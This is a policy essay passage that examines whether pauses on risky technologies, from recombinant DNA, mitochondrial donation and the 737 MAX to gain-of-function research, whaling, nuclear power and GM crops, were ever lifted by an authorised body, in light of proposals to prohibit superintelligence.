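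Supporters of a permanent limit do not need a body that weighs benefits, but they still need someone to decide which systems the limit covers. Similarly, a customs officer has to identify a forbidden plant but not judge its value. Deciding which systems are covered is easier than the job Hanson's committee would have, but autonomy and generality come in degrees, and companies would have good reason to build systems just under the limit or to join several permitted systems together. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to outlaw the most advanced AI would need officials to make the same kind of decision.

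The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that people sought in 2023. The prohibition has features of both, since it has no end date but could be lifted if the two conditions were met.

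The signers say the prohibition should not end before both conditions are met, but they do not say that anyone must end it then. Nor do they say who would decide whether the scientific consensus was broad enough. A well-known minority of scientists could dispute it for years, and without a decision the prohibition would continue. Neither condition requires anyone to show that the technology would be beneficial, although the public would presumably consider the benefits before giving its support. The signers set out criteria for a permitting body but did not create one. MIRI offers its draft treaty as a description of how such a prohibition could work in practice.

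### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls are one way to measure public buy-in, and the results vary with the question. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults called the speed of AI development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to the pollster's summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was highly important, which is the reason President Trump gives for not slowing down.

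Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a slower pace, a pause or a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That view is closer to Amodei's pacing than to PauseAI's proposal, although PauseAI cited earlier American polls in which 64% to 69% supported a pause.

Opposition to superintelligence in particular is also widespread. In an October 2026 poll, more than half of US voters opposed companies building it, as Mousicos reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026). A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its statement a year earlier. In that poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the existing course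 of fast, unregulated development.

The institute that published the poll was also campaigning for a prohibition, and "until proven safe" is easy to agree with. A respondent might imagine a few years of testing, while Barnett thinks such proof could take centuries. The 64% may therefore include many people who would support a short pause but object to a very long one. These polls covered only Americans, and the signers of the 2025 statement did not say whose support would count.

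## Pauses that an authorised body lifted

Taken literally, Hanson's claim can be refuted by one clear counterexample. The full sentence, from the post *this time is always different* on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes a committee that waits until a change "seems good to them to allow". The committee only has to form its own view of the change and act on it, even if that view is wrong. The best candidates are the limits on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, Britain's ban on a fertility treatment, the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, and an American pause in funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

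### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to give *E. coli* DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

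In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows researchers complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead in laboratories whose precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should still wait.

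This seven-month deferral does not count against Hanson, because nobody had the authority to impose it. The participants stopped voluntarily and resumed when they chose. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biology, became a permitting body in June 1976, when it issued guidelines that bound the researchers it paid. NIH set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory, and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. It banned some experiments, such as cloning the genes for potent toxins or releasing altered organisms outdoors. An advisory committee, requested in the 1974 letter, recommended changes to the rules, and the NIH director decided. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. Private companies were exempt, though many said they would comply.

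NIH then had to find out whether the fears were justified. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that adding DNA to K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ. A team under Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH also tested the danger directly, using polyoma, a mouse virus so infectious that a tiny dose causes a detectable infection. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they put the virus's DNA into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. If bacteria could deliver a working virus to an animal, these mice should have caught it.

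The results appeared in *Science* in 1979. Mice that received live bacteria carrying the viral DNA on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, did not become infected. Some preparations of a bacterial virus carrying two joined copies of the polyoma genome did infect mice, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Critics answered that this was a new route of infection, and that tests of one virus in one species of bacteria could not establish how risky it was to clone other DNA. The experiment was still a fair test of one of the most specific fears in the 1974 letter.

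NIH loosened the rules in steps. A revision that took effect in January 1979 lowered the precautions for many experiments and exempted others. By 1980, most work with K-12 needed only the lowest level of containment, and in 1982 NIH replaced its remaining bans with case-by-case review. The 1979 revision came out shortly before the polyoma papers, so NIH seems to have based it mainly on the judgement of experts at Falmouth and at a later meeting on viruses.

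Congress and local government both put pressure on NIH. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, none of which passed. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted to halt the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After months of hearings, a board of local residents with no stake in the research recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977.

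Meanwhile, biologists complained that they were losing ground to laboratories abroad, and the first biotechnology companies wanted to expand. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that this competition did more than new evidence to loosen the rules. If so, outside pressure made the change come sooner, and the case is mixed. But NIH kept the power to refuse throughout, and it could cite findings about the organisms themselves. It has also run the system for half a century. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed a successor that would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes.

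Recombinant DNA has a different weakness as a counterexample, because the committee was never the kind of panel Hanson seems to have in mind, whose members have little to gain by saying yes. In its early years nearly all of its members were scientists, whose profession wanted to use the technique. Most people on the committee took the benefits for granted and asked how much precaution each experiment needed. Even after the government enlarged the committee in 1978, members of the public held only about a third of the seats.

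### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry 37 genes of their own, which a child inherits from the mother. Faults in those genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into an egg, or a newly fertilised egg, from a donor with healthy mitochondria. The child gets almost all its DNA from the parents and a tiny part from the donor. A daughter would pass that part on to her own children, so an error could affect later generations.

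British law barred clinics from implanting embryos made with donated mitochondria. In 2008, Parliament amended the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act to let ministers lift the bar for treatments that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, provided both Houses approved. Parliament set no end date, so the bar would have continued without a vote.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the country's fertility regulator, convened a scientific panel at the government's request. The panel, which reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014, asked how many faulty mitochondria were carried over with the nucleus, whether treated embryos developed normally, and whether one of the two available techniques was safer. In 2014 it reported no evidence that either technique was unsafe, and listed experiments it wanted done before any clinic treated a patient. The HFEA also consulted the public.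 The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, had concluded in 2012 that families could ethically use the treatment if research showed it to be acceptably safe and effective.

The House of Commons voted to lift the bar on February 3, 2015, by 382 to 128, and the House of Lords agreed three weeks later by 280 to 48. Members of the Commons voted by conscience rather than on party lines. Clinics still could not start, because the HFEA was waiting for further experiments. These showed that few faulty mitochondria survived the transfer in most embryos, but that the faulty mitochondria could multiply again in some stem cells grown from the embryos. In November 2016 the panel recommended cautious use for women whom ordinary embryo screening was unlikely to help. The HFEA agreed in December and licensed a clinic in Newcastle in March 2017. One of its committees must still approve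 each patient, and does so only where a child would face a significant risk of serious disease.

In July 2025, the Newcastle team reported eight babies born to seven women. All eight were developing normally. Tests found some of the mothers' faulty mitochondrial DNA in three babies, at levels well below those that usually cause disease. Doctors will have to follow the children for years to learn whether those levels stay low.

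Outside pressure doesn't explain the result. Patients' charities and the Wellcome Trust, a large funder of medical research, campaigned for the change, and churches campaigned against it or for delay, but any regulator faces such lobbying. No court intervened. A baby was born in Mexico in April 2016 after an American doctor used the technique there, but the Commons had voted 14 months earlier, and the HFEA did not hurry in response to the birth.

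The United States had much the same evidence but took a different course. In December 2015, Congress added a clause to the annual budget that barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to use such embryos. Two months later, an expert committee that the agency had commissioned concluded that limited trials could be ethical. The clause expires every year, but Congress has repeatedly renewed it despite this conclusion. The British pause had no expiry date, yet it ended because somebody had the job of examining the evidence and the power to act on it.

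The HFEA fits the description, even if Hanson could object that Parliament is a legislature and not a committee. Parliament's vote allowed the HFEA to issue a licence but didn't require it to, and the HFEA withheld one for more than a year while it waited for evidence. Its committees weigh the likely benefit to a patient against the risk, which is about as close as any regulator comes to asking whether a change is good. The case is small, since the HFEA had approved treatment for only a few dozen women by mid-2025. But Britain was the first country to legalise deliberately altering the DNA that people pass to their descendants, and few people in 2008 would have considered that a routine thing to permit.

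### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. On March 12 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it saw no basis for doing the same, but it issued its own order the next day, after most other large aviation countries had acted. This left the aircraft grounded worldwide three days after the second crash.

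The regulators needed no new treaty, because existing international aviation rules let each country control its own airspace. An airline also gains little from permission to take off if the destination country won't let it land. Each regulator's refusal therefore made other regulators' permission less useful, and a government that wanted to keep the planes flying had less reason to resist grounding them.

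The FAA could state fairly precisely what Boeing had to show. Boeing rewrote the software so that it compared two sensors instead of relying on one, acted only once per incident and could not overpower the pilots. Boeing also had to separate some wiring. FAA pilots flew the modified aircraft in the summer of 2020, and airline crews from several countries tried the new training in simulators. The agency published its proposed requirements for comment, then lifted the grounding order on November 18, 2020, after 20 months. Airlines still had to modify each aircraft and retrain its pilots before it could carry passengers.

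Before the crashes, other regulators had usually copied American approvals, but they made their own decisions about this one. Brazil cleared the plane within a week. Canada and the European Union cleared it in January 2021 after their own reviews, and let pilots silence a distracting false alarm, which the FAA did not allow. The European regulator also got Boeing to commit to further improvements to the sensor system. China's regulator waited until December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the plane again until January 2023. Trade tension with the United States may account for part of that delay, so China's decision is harder to classify.

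Boeing had strong reasons to push for an early end to the grounding, but the intense pressure did not determine when it ended. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, and the company stopped building the aircraft in January 2020. Its executives kept predicting an early return to service until the head of the FAA, who had already told staff to take whatever time they needed, publicly rebuked them. Boeing dismissed its chief executive in December 2019. From March 2020, the pandemic made waiting easier because airlines were parking aircraft they could not fill.

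The 737 MAX is good evidence that officials can keep an expensive pause in place and later lift it, but it is weak evidence about big changes, because the FAA was deciding on a single product that had already carried passengers for nearly two years. Regulators asked whether Boeing had fixed the plane, not whether the world was better off with it, and their question was narrower than passengers may have assumed. The FAA's 2020 finding concerned the aircraft's design and could not guarantee how well Boeing would build each plane. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it.

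### American pauses on risky virus research

Gain-of-function research gives a germ a new property, such as the ability to spread more easily, so that scientists can learn how dangerous it might become. In 2011, two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Researchers in the field voluntarily stopped such work for a year. The US government paused funding for some gain-of-function projects in 2014, after what NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* calls a "series of laboratory biosafety incidents" at federal facilities.

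On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). It had no similar control over work it did not fund, so it asked those researchers to stop voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH eventually exempted about half of the stopped projects, which let them resume.

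Officials announced at the start how the pause would end. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside advisers, would weigh the risks and benefits of the research and compare it with safer ways to get the same knowledge. The National Academies would hold a conference where other scientists could criticise the draft advice. The government would then adopt a policy and end the pause. Officials allowed six months to deliberate and three to write the policy, and aimed to finish within a year.

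The funding pause on gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote a risk and benefit analysis of more than a thousand pages, and the advisory board reported in May 2016 that only a small part of the research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The White House issued guidance on January 9, 2017, days before a new president took office. The health department needed another eleven months to turn it into a working procedure. NIH removed the pause on the day the procedure appeared, according to its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that scientists who planned to resume experiments were relieved. Some experts noted that nobody had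 settled how to publish the results responsibly.

The new procedure covered any project likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Before funding such a project, NIH had to send it to a panel at the health department, which asked whether the potential benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work as well. NIH referred two projects in 2018. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the department's preparedness office, reports that the panel accepted both after recommending changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. The panel had found no safer method that would answer the same questions as well. NIH released the money in 2019.

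The panel's advice did not bind the funding agency, and by January 2023 it had reviewed only three proposals, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Perhaps very few projects were dangerous enough to qualify, or perhaps NIH, which decided what to refer, was missing some. In *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the department to improve its oversight. GAO later found that the department did not always share key information from its risk reviews with the public. Outsiders therefore had trouble telling whether the panel was careful or idle, and after COVID-19 many were not inclined to trust it.

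The government wrote a broader policy in 2024, and universities prepared to follow it from May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order cut off federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and suspended related projects. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) cites a White House statement that this pause would last until the government had "a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy". It also reports that Trump implied such work could have caused the pandemic. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told researchers how the agency would terminate or suspend their projects.

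The White House science office had 120 days to write the replacement but missed the deadline that September. One critic quoted in *Reason* saw no practical reason for the delay. The office issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

The new policy combines a ban with a permitting body. It permanently denies federal funding to research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. Projects that merely might produce such an outcome go to a new government-wide review board, which is supposed to advise within 90 days on whether a project falls outside the ban. Researchers must submit a full assessment of risks and benefits. According to a footnote, a project's possible contribution to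 vaccines and drugs should count in its favour. In an emergency, or for national security, agency heads can ask for a 30-day review if they think the benefits exceed the risks.

Even with the policy published, the suspension continues until the agencies have issued their own instructions and set up the board. It then ends, and NIH can begin to process the stopped projects, as NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains. The board was due by October 18. The instructions were due by November 17 according to one passage of the policy, and by January 16, 2027 according to another. In mid-November, 18 months after Trump's order, Harvard Medical School still listed the research as paused.

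NIH stopped 40 projects in 2025, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so it is an unlikely cause of the next pandemic. Some of the other projects study antibodies and do not use germs directly. The American Society for Microbiology thinks the banned categories are so broad that the policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

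In both American pauses, the government promised to let research resume once it had a new policy, then fell far behind schedule while the research stayed stopped by default. When a pause ends this way, its length depends on how quickly officials work rather than on how dangerous the research is. A tuberculosis project can remain suspended because a board does not exist yet, even though nobody has concluded that the project is dangerous. The 2014 pause differed in that advisers began studying the risks and benefits as soon as it started, and their finding shaped the policy that ended it.

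The 2025 order also shows that a favourable decision may not last. A new government overturned a permitting procedure that had operated for seven years, a day before a stricter version was due to begin. In Hanson's account, by contrast, outside forces unblock what committees have blocked.

### Which cases meet the whole claim

| Case | Who could refuse | How long the stop lasted | What they had to find | Scale |
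|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | The NIH director, on a committee's advice | About six years for the last banned experiments | That the work was safe enough with precautions | A new field of science and industry |
| Mitochondrial donation | Parliament, then the HFEA | More than eight years from the amended law to the first licence | That it was safe enough and likely to help the patient | A few dozen patients so far |
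| Boeing 737 MAX | Each country's aviation regulator | 20 months in the United States | That Boeing had fixed the fault | One aircraft model |
| Virus research, 2014–2017 | Federal funding agencies | 38 months | For each later project, that benefits justified risks | About 20 projects |

Mitochondrial donation meets every part of Hanson's description. Named people with legal authority held the treatment back, studied it, concluded that it would probably do more good than harm to certain patients, and allowed it for them. The virus pause of 2014 comes close, but the panel that weighed benefits could only advise, and it did so project by project after the general pause had ended. In the other two cases, the decision-makers checked for safety and assumed the benefit, so those cases are counterexamples only on the looser reading of "good".

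Hanson's claim as worded is therefore false, unless "change" means only the very largest changes, in which case he has a stronger argument. Recombinant DNA is the only one of the four that transformed an industry, and NIH did not apply a benefit test to it. Nobody has yet held back a change of that size across much of the world, judged it beneficial and then released it. The four cases also can't refute his remark that committees have "typically" gone on blocking, because the list includes only pauses that ended. Measuring how often pauses end this way would require counting all of them, including the forgotten ones.

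The successful pauses had several features in common. Each was narrow, so biologists could do most other experiments, fertility clinics stayed open and airlines flew other planes. The expertise and money were therefore still there when permission came. Authorities had only a few, easily found parties to watch: researchers on federal grants, a handful of clinics or a single manufacturer. A specific person or body had to decide whether to lift the pause, and someone else was waiting for the decision and would complain about a delay. The US government's halt of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 had most of these features too.

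The authorised bodies also had questions that an experiment could answer, such as whether mice caught the virus or whether the software relied on a single sensor. Questions about "significant negative societal consequences", the phrase in the 2026 virus policy, are much harder to test. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall pointed out to *Science* that a researcher often can't know what an experiment will produce until it is over.

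To get their answers, the authorities usually had to permit a confined version of what they had stopped. NIH let Rowe and Martin clone a virus in a sealed laboratory. British researchers could create and study treated embryos under licence, so long as nobody implanted them, and Boeing could fly the 737 MAX without passengers. In each case, officials could trust that the test would stay separate from general use while they decided. During the virus pause they relied more on written analysis, partly because the main danger was a laboratory escape, which an experiment could itself cause.

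## Pauses that outside events ended, or that never ended

Hanson wrote that committees have "typically just blocked change indefinitely", and several well-known pauses support that. The strongest example is commercial whaling. Governments stopped it, promised a review by a fixed date and got a usable answer from their own scientists, but never allowed it to resume. Japan's rejection of the gun is the most famous example, but much weaker evidence.

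### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

By the usual account, Portuguese sailors brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and by the 1590s Japan could land 40,000 gunmen in its invasion of Korea. In 1603 the Tokugawa family founded a military government, the shogunate, which ruled a mostly peaceful country until 1868.

Noel Perrin, a Dartmouth English professor, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese abandoned firearms. Watt (1979) summarizes his account in a review, *A Giant Step Back*. The samurai, who had spent their careers mastering the sword and bow, resented peasants who could kill them after a little training with a gun. The government made gunmaking a monopoly and allowed very few guns to be made, and people gradually stopped using them. When Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships in 1853, Japan's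 rulers saw that they could not defend the country with medieval weapons, and they eventually ordered it to rearm.

Japanese historians reject Perrin's account. If it were accurate, it would fit Hanson's view perfectly, because an authority would have blocked a powerful technology for some 250 years until a foreign navy forced it to stop. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects the historians' findings, many of which come from local gun registers. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had only 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a major uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his area, and his successor gave them back the next year.

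Galindo García (2026) argues in *Tools and regalia* that in peacetime commoners came to use guns as farm tools and warriors came to use them as emblems of rank. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and 2,500 a year in the 1660s, so output peaked decades after the Japanese had supposedly given guns up. Output then fell steeply towards 1700, but perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation.

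The shogunate's gun controls were closer to a licensing system than a ban. From 1607 the shogunate tried to confine gunmaking to one town, where smiths needed approval for their orders and later received a stipend even if they made nothing. Hunters carried licences, and farmers borrowed guns from their lord to drive boar and deer off their crops. A village could refuse a gun to someone it thought selfish. Officials allowed uses they considered beneficial but forbade villagers to shoot one another over land and water.

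But military technology did stagnate. The Japanese knew from 1643 of flintlocks, which were more advanced than matchlocks, but never adopted them widely. Some historians think this happened simply because there were no wars to fight. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a 2021 blog post by lupusyonderboy, quotes Alexander Astroth's view that the shogunate ended innovation deliberately. Both could be partly right, since a government that fears rebellion has good reason to keep its lords poorly armed.

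Perry's arrival ended the stagnation, although villagers had begun using guns against bandits in the 1840s and some scholars had already urged the government to adopt Western weapons. The shogunate was short of money and let regional lords rearm, and two of their domains led its overthrow in 1868. The case supports Hanson on one narrow point, that a foreign threat ended a long freeze in military technology. Nobody was responsible for reviewing the freeze, and no one had set a condition for ending it. Watt also doubted that a closed feudal society in a long peace could prove much about controlling technology elsewhere.

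### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits for its member countries under a treaty signed in 1946. For decades it set them too high, and whalers drove several species close to extinction. In July 1982 its members voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The same rule required the commission to keep the limits under review, using the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, the commission was to assess the effects of the zero limits on whale stocks and consider other limits.

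The IWC therefore had legal authority, a question to answer and a deadline. Its scientific committee began assessing whales stock by stock. By 1990 it had assessed only some stocks, but it estimated that several hundred thousand minke whales, a relatively small species, lived around Antarctica alone. The committee also developed a formula to calculate how many whales people could safely kill.

The formula uses records of past catches and estimates of current whale numbers from surveys at sea. It allows no catch from a stock that has fallen below 54% of its estimated size before whaling, and it lowers the limit when surveys are uncertain or out of date. The scientists tested the formula by simulating a century of whaling many times. In some simulations they assumed that the catch records were false or the surveys biased, to check that the formula would still protect the whales.

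The committee recommended its method unanimously, but the commission declined to adopt it in 1993. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned, complaining that the commission had treated its scientists' advice "with such contempt". In 1994 the commission accepted the method but would not use it until members had agreed on an inspection system. They had good reason to want one, because Russian scientists had just revealed that Soviet fleets had killed nearly 180,000 more whales than they reported. Talks on inspection deadlocked in 2006, and the limits are still zero.

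The whaling moratorium has lasted partly because changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. If 80 countries vote, 21 can keep the limits at zero. In 2006 supporters of whaling won a vote by 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because a bare majority could not change the limits.

A deeper reason is that many governments no longer cared mainly about the number of whales. Australia, Britain and others had come to oppose commercial whaling in itself, partly because it is hard to kill a whale quickly. The review of whale stocks that members had agreed to in 1982 could not resolve that objection. Members had promised only to "consider" new limits, so those who later voted against whaling did not break their promise.

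Countries that wanted to hunt found ways around the pause. Norway had formally objected to the 1982 decision, so it was not bound by it, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed in 2006. Japan killed whales under scientific research permits for three decades, then left the commission in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters. These workarounds made it easier for the pause to continue, because the countries with most to gain from lifting it no longer needed the commission's permission.

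Whaling is the clearest case of a planned review that did not lead to permission. It is less useful as evidence of the harm pauses do, because whaling was an old industry with a shrinking market and the world has lost little by restricting it. Several whale populations have recovered strongly, so supporters of the moratorium consider it a success. But Hanson questions whether a committee can grant permission after favourable findings, and the IWC has a poor record of doing so.

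### Nuclear power in the United States

No American regulator ever ordered a general stop to nuclear construction, though Hanson considers nuclear energy "the classic example" of indefinite blocking. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors until 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done so since. Both could refuse a licence or demand a safer design, but neither had the job of deciding whether the country needed more nuclear power.

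The rules for American nuclear reactors became stricter in the late 1960s and the 1970s, often while crews were already building. If a regulator changes the standard for pipe supports after workers have installed them, the owner has to pay for a new design, for removing the old supports and for interest on its loans during the delay. The nuclear power study in Jeffrey Heninger's series *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) found that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Apart from two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, no American reactor begun after 1978 had been finished by 2023, which AI Impacts calls almost "a de facto moratorium".

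People disagree about how much of the slump to blame on regulation. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so the technology itself doesn't have to be so expensive. Federal rules require builders to document every weld and cable, and Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites an NRC staff estimate that such quality rules add 15–25% to construction costs.

But nuclear power had also become a worse investment. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates raised the cost of plants that take a decade to build. Utilities were cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A study led by Philip Eash-Gates (2020) found that over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising labour. Stricter rules can make supervision more expensive, so the two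 explanations overlap, but poor management and low productivity would have raised costs even under lenient rules.

AI Impacts gives a rough estimate of how much cheaper construction could lower the price of nuclear electricity. If nuclear electricity costs $150 per megawatt-hour and construction accounts for 80% of that, or $120, building at South Korean prices would cut the construction cost to $30 and the total to $60. That is less than the $70–160 estimated for coal but within the $40–70 range for natural gas. American utilities with access to cheap gas might therefore have built few reactors even at South Korean prices. Those prices also reflect wages and long practice with the same designs.

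Much of the benefit of more nuclear power would have come from cleaner air. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion a year and avoid about 20,000 early deaths, while replacing gas would save little money and avoid about 2,000 deaths. Closing half of Germany's reactors added an estimated $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, along with 1,100 extra deaths from air pollution. The benefit from avoiding accidents and waste was about $0.2 billion a year. The German estimate is some of the best evidence for Hanson's claim that regions that block big changes fare badly.

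Some American states did impose formal pauses. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of the most radioactive waste. The condition for lifting the ban was clear, but meeting it depended on the federal government, which has never opened a permanent repository for spent fuel from power stations, and the Commission has never made the finding. Wisconsin had a similar law, which its legislature repealed in 2016 without waiting for a repository. Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia later lifted their restrictions in much the same way.

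Elected politicians also forced the NRC to change. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which cut fees for developers of advanced reactors. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its licensing would not needlessly limit nuclear energy's benefits to society. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its rules and limit design changes during construction. The administration blamed an "outdated and overly risk-averse" approach for a shortage of reactors to supply industries including AI, according to Fierce Network, a trade publication. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) questions whether the risks of fast-tracked reactors are justified if they mainly power AI instead of serving the public.

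Reviews have become faster. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application and well ahead of the original schedule. It will take years to learn whether reactors have become cheaper, because utilities first have to build some. A later president could reverse the changes. Pielke points out that Congress has not written the limits on design changes into law.

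The history of nuclear power in the United States supports Hanson's view that regulators can hold a technology back for decades and that outsiders then have to intervene. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept issuing licences to companies that could afford to meet its rules and did, so this wasn't a case of a committee waiting for evidence. Japan's nuclear industry is a partial exception. Its reactors shut down after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and a new regulator has since cleared some to restart after checking each against stricter standards.

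### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

Between October 1998 and May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops, though it never passed a law to stop approvals. Companies needed approval under EU law, and governments voted on a crop when they disagreed about it. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had enough votes to block a majority, said they would try to prevent further approvals until the EU had new rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have approved crops when governments deadlocked, but it did not.

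The governments had made lifting the pause conditional on new legislation, not on any finding about the crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina, whose farmers grew GM crops for export, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The EU adopted its new rules that September and applied them from April 2004. A month later, after governments had again failed to agree, the Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn.

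In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had maintained a general moratorium and caused "undue delay" in its approvals. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. The freeze had ended before the ruling, but the complaint may have hurried the Commission. The case is mixed because the EU had started drafting the new rules in 2001, well before the complaint, and approvals might have resumed at about the same time without it.

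After the pause, the EU's use of GM crops resumed mostly through imports. European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, but the only GM crop they grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, and most of it is in Spain. The EU also approved a GM potato in 2010, but its developer, BASF, gave up on the European market two years later, and a court annulled the approval in 2013.

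Evidence of safety made little difference to the cultivation of GM crops. In 2010 the Commission reviewed 130 research projects that the EU had funded over 25 years and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2015 the EU let governments ban the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, and 17 countries banned GM cultivation throughout their territory. As with whaling, opponents had objections that a favourable safety finding could not resolve.

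The EU has been more willing to loosen its rules for gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the strict GM law. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed on a regulation that treats many of these plants much like conventional ones. Officials first check that a plant has only a limited number of changes, all of which could also arise in ordinary breeding. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides stay under the GM law. The new rules apply only after a two-year transition, so the 2018 ruling still governs what farmers can plant.

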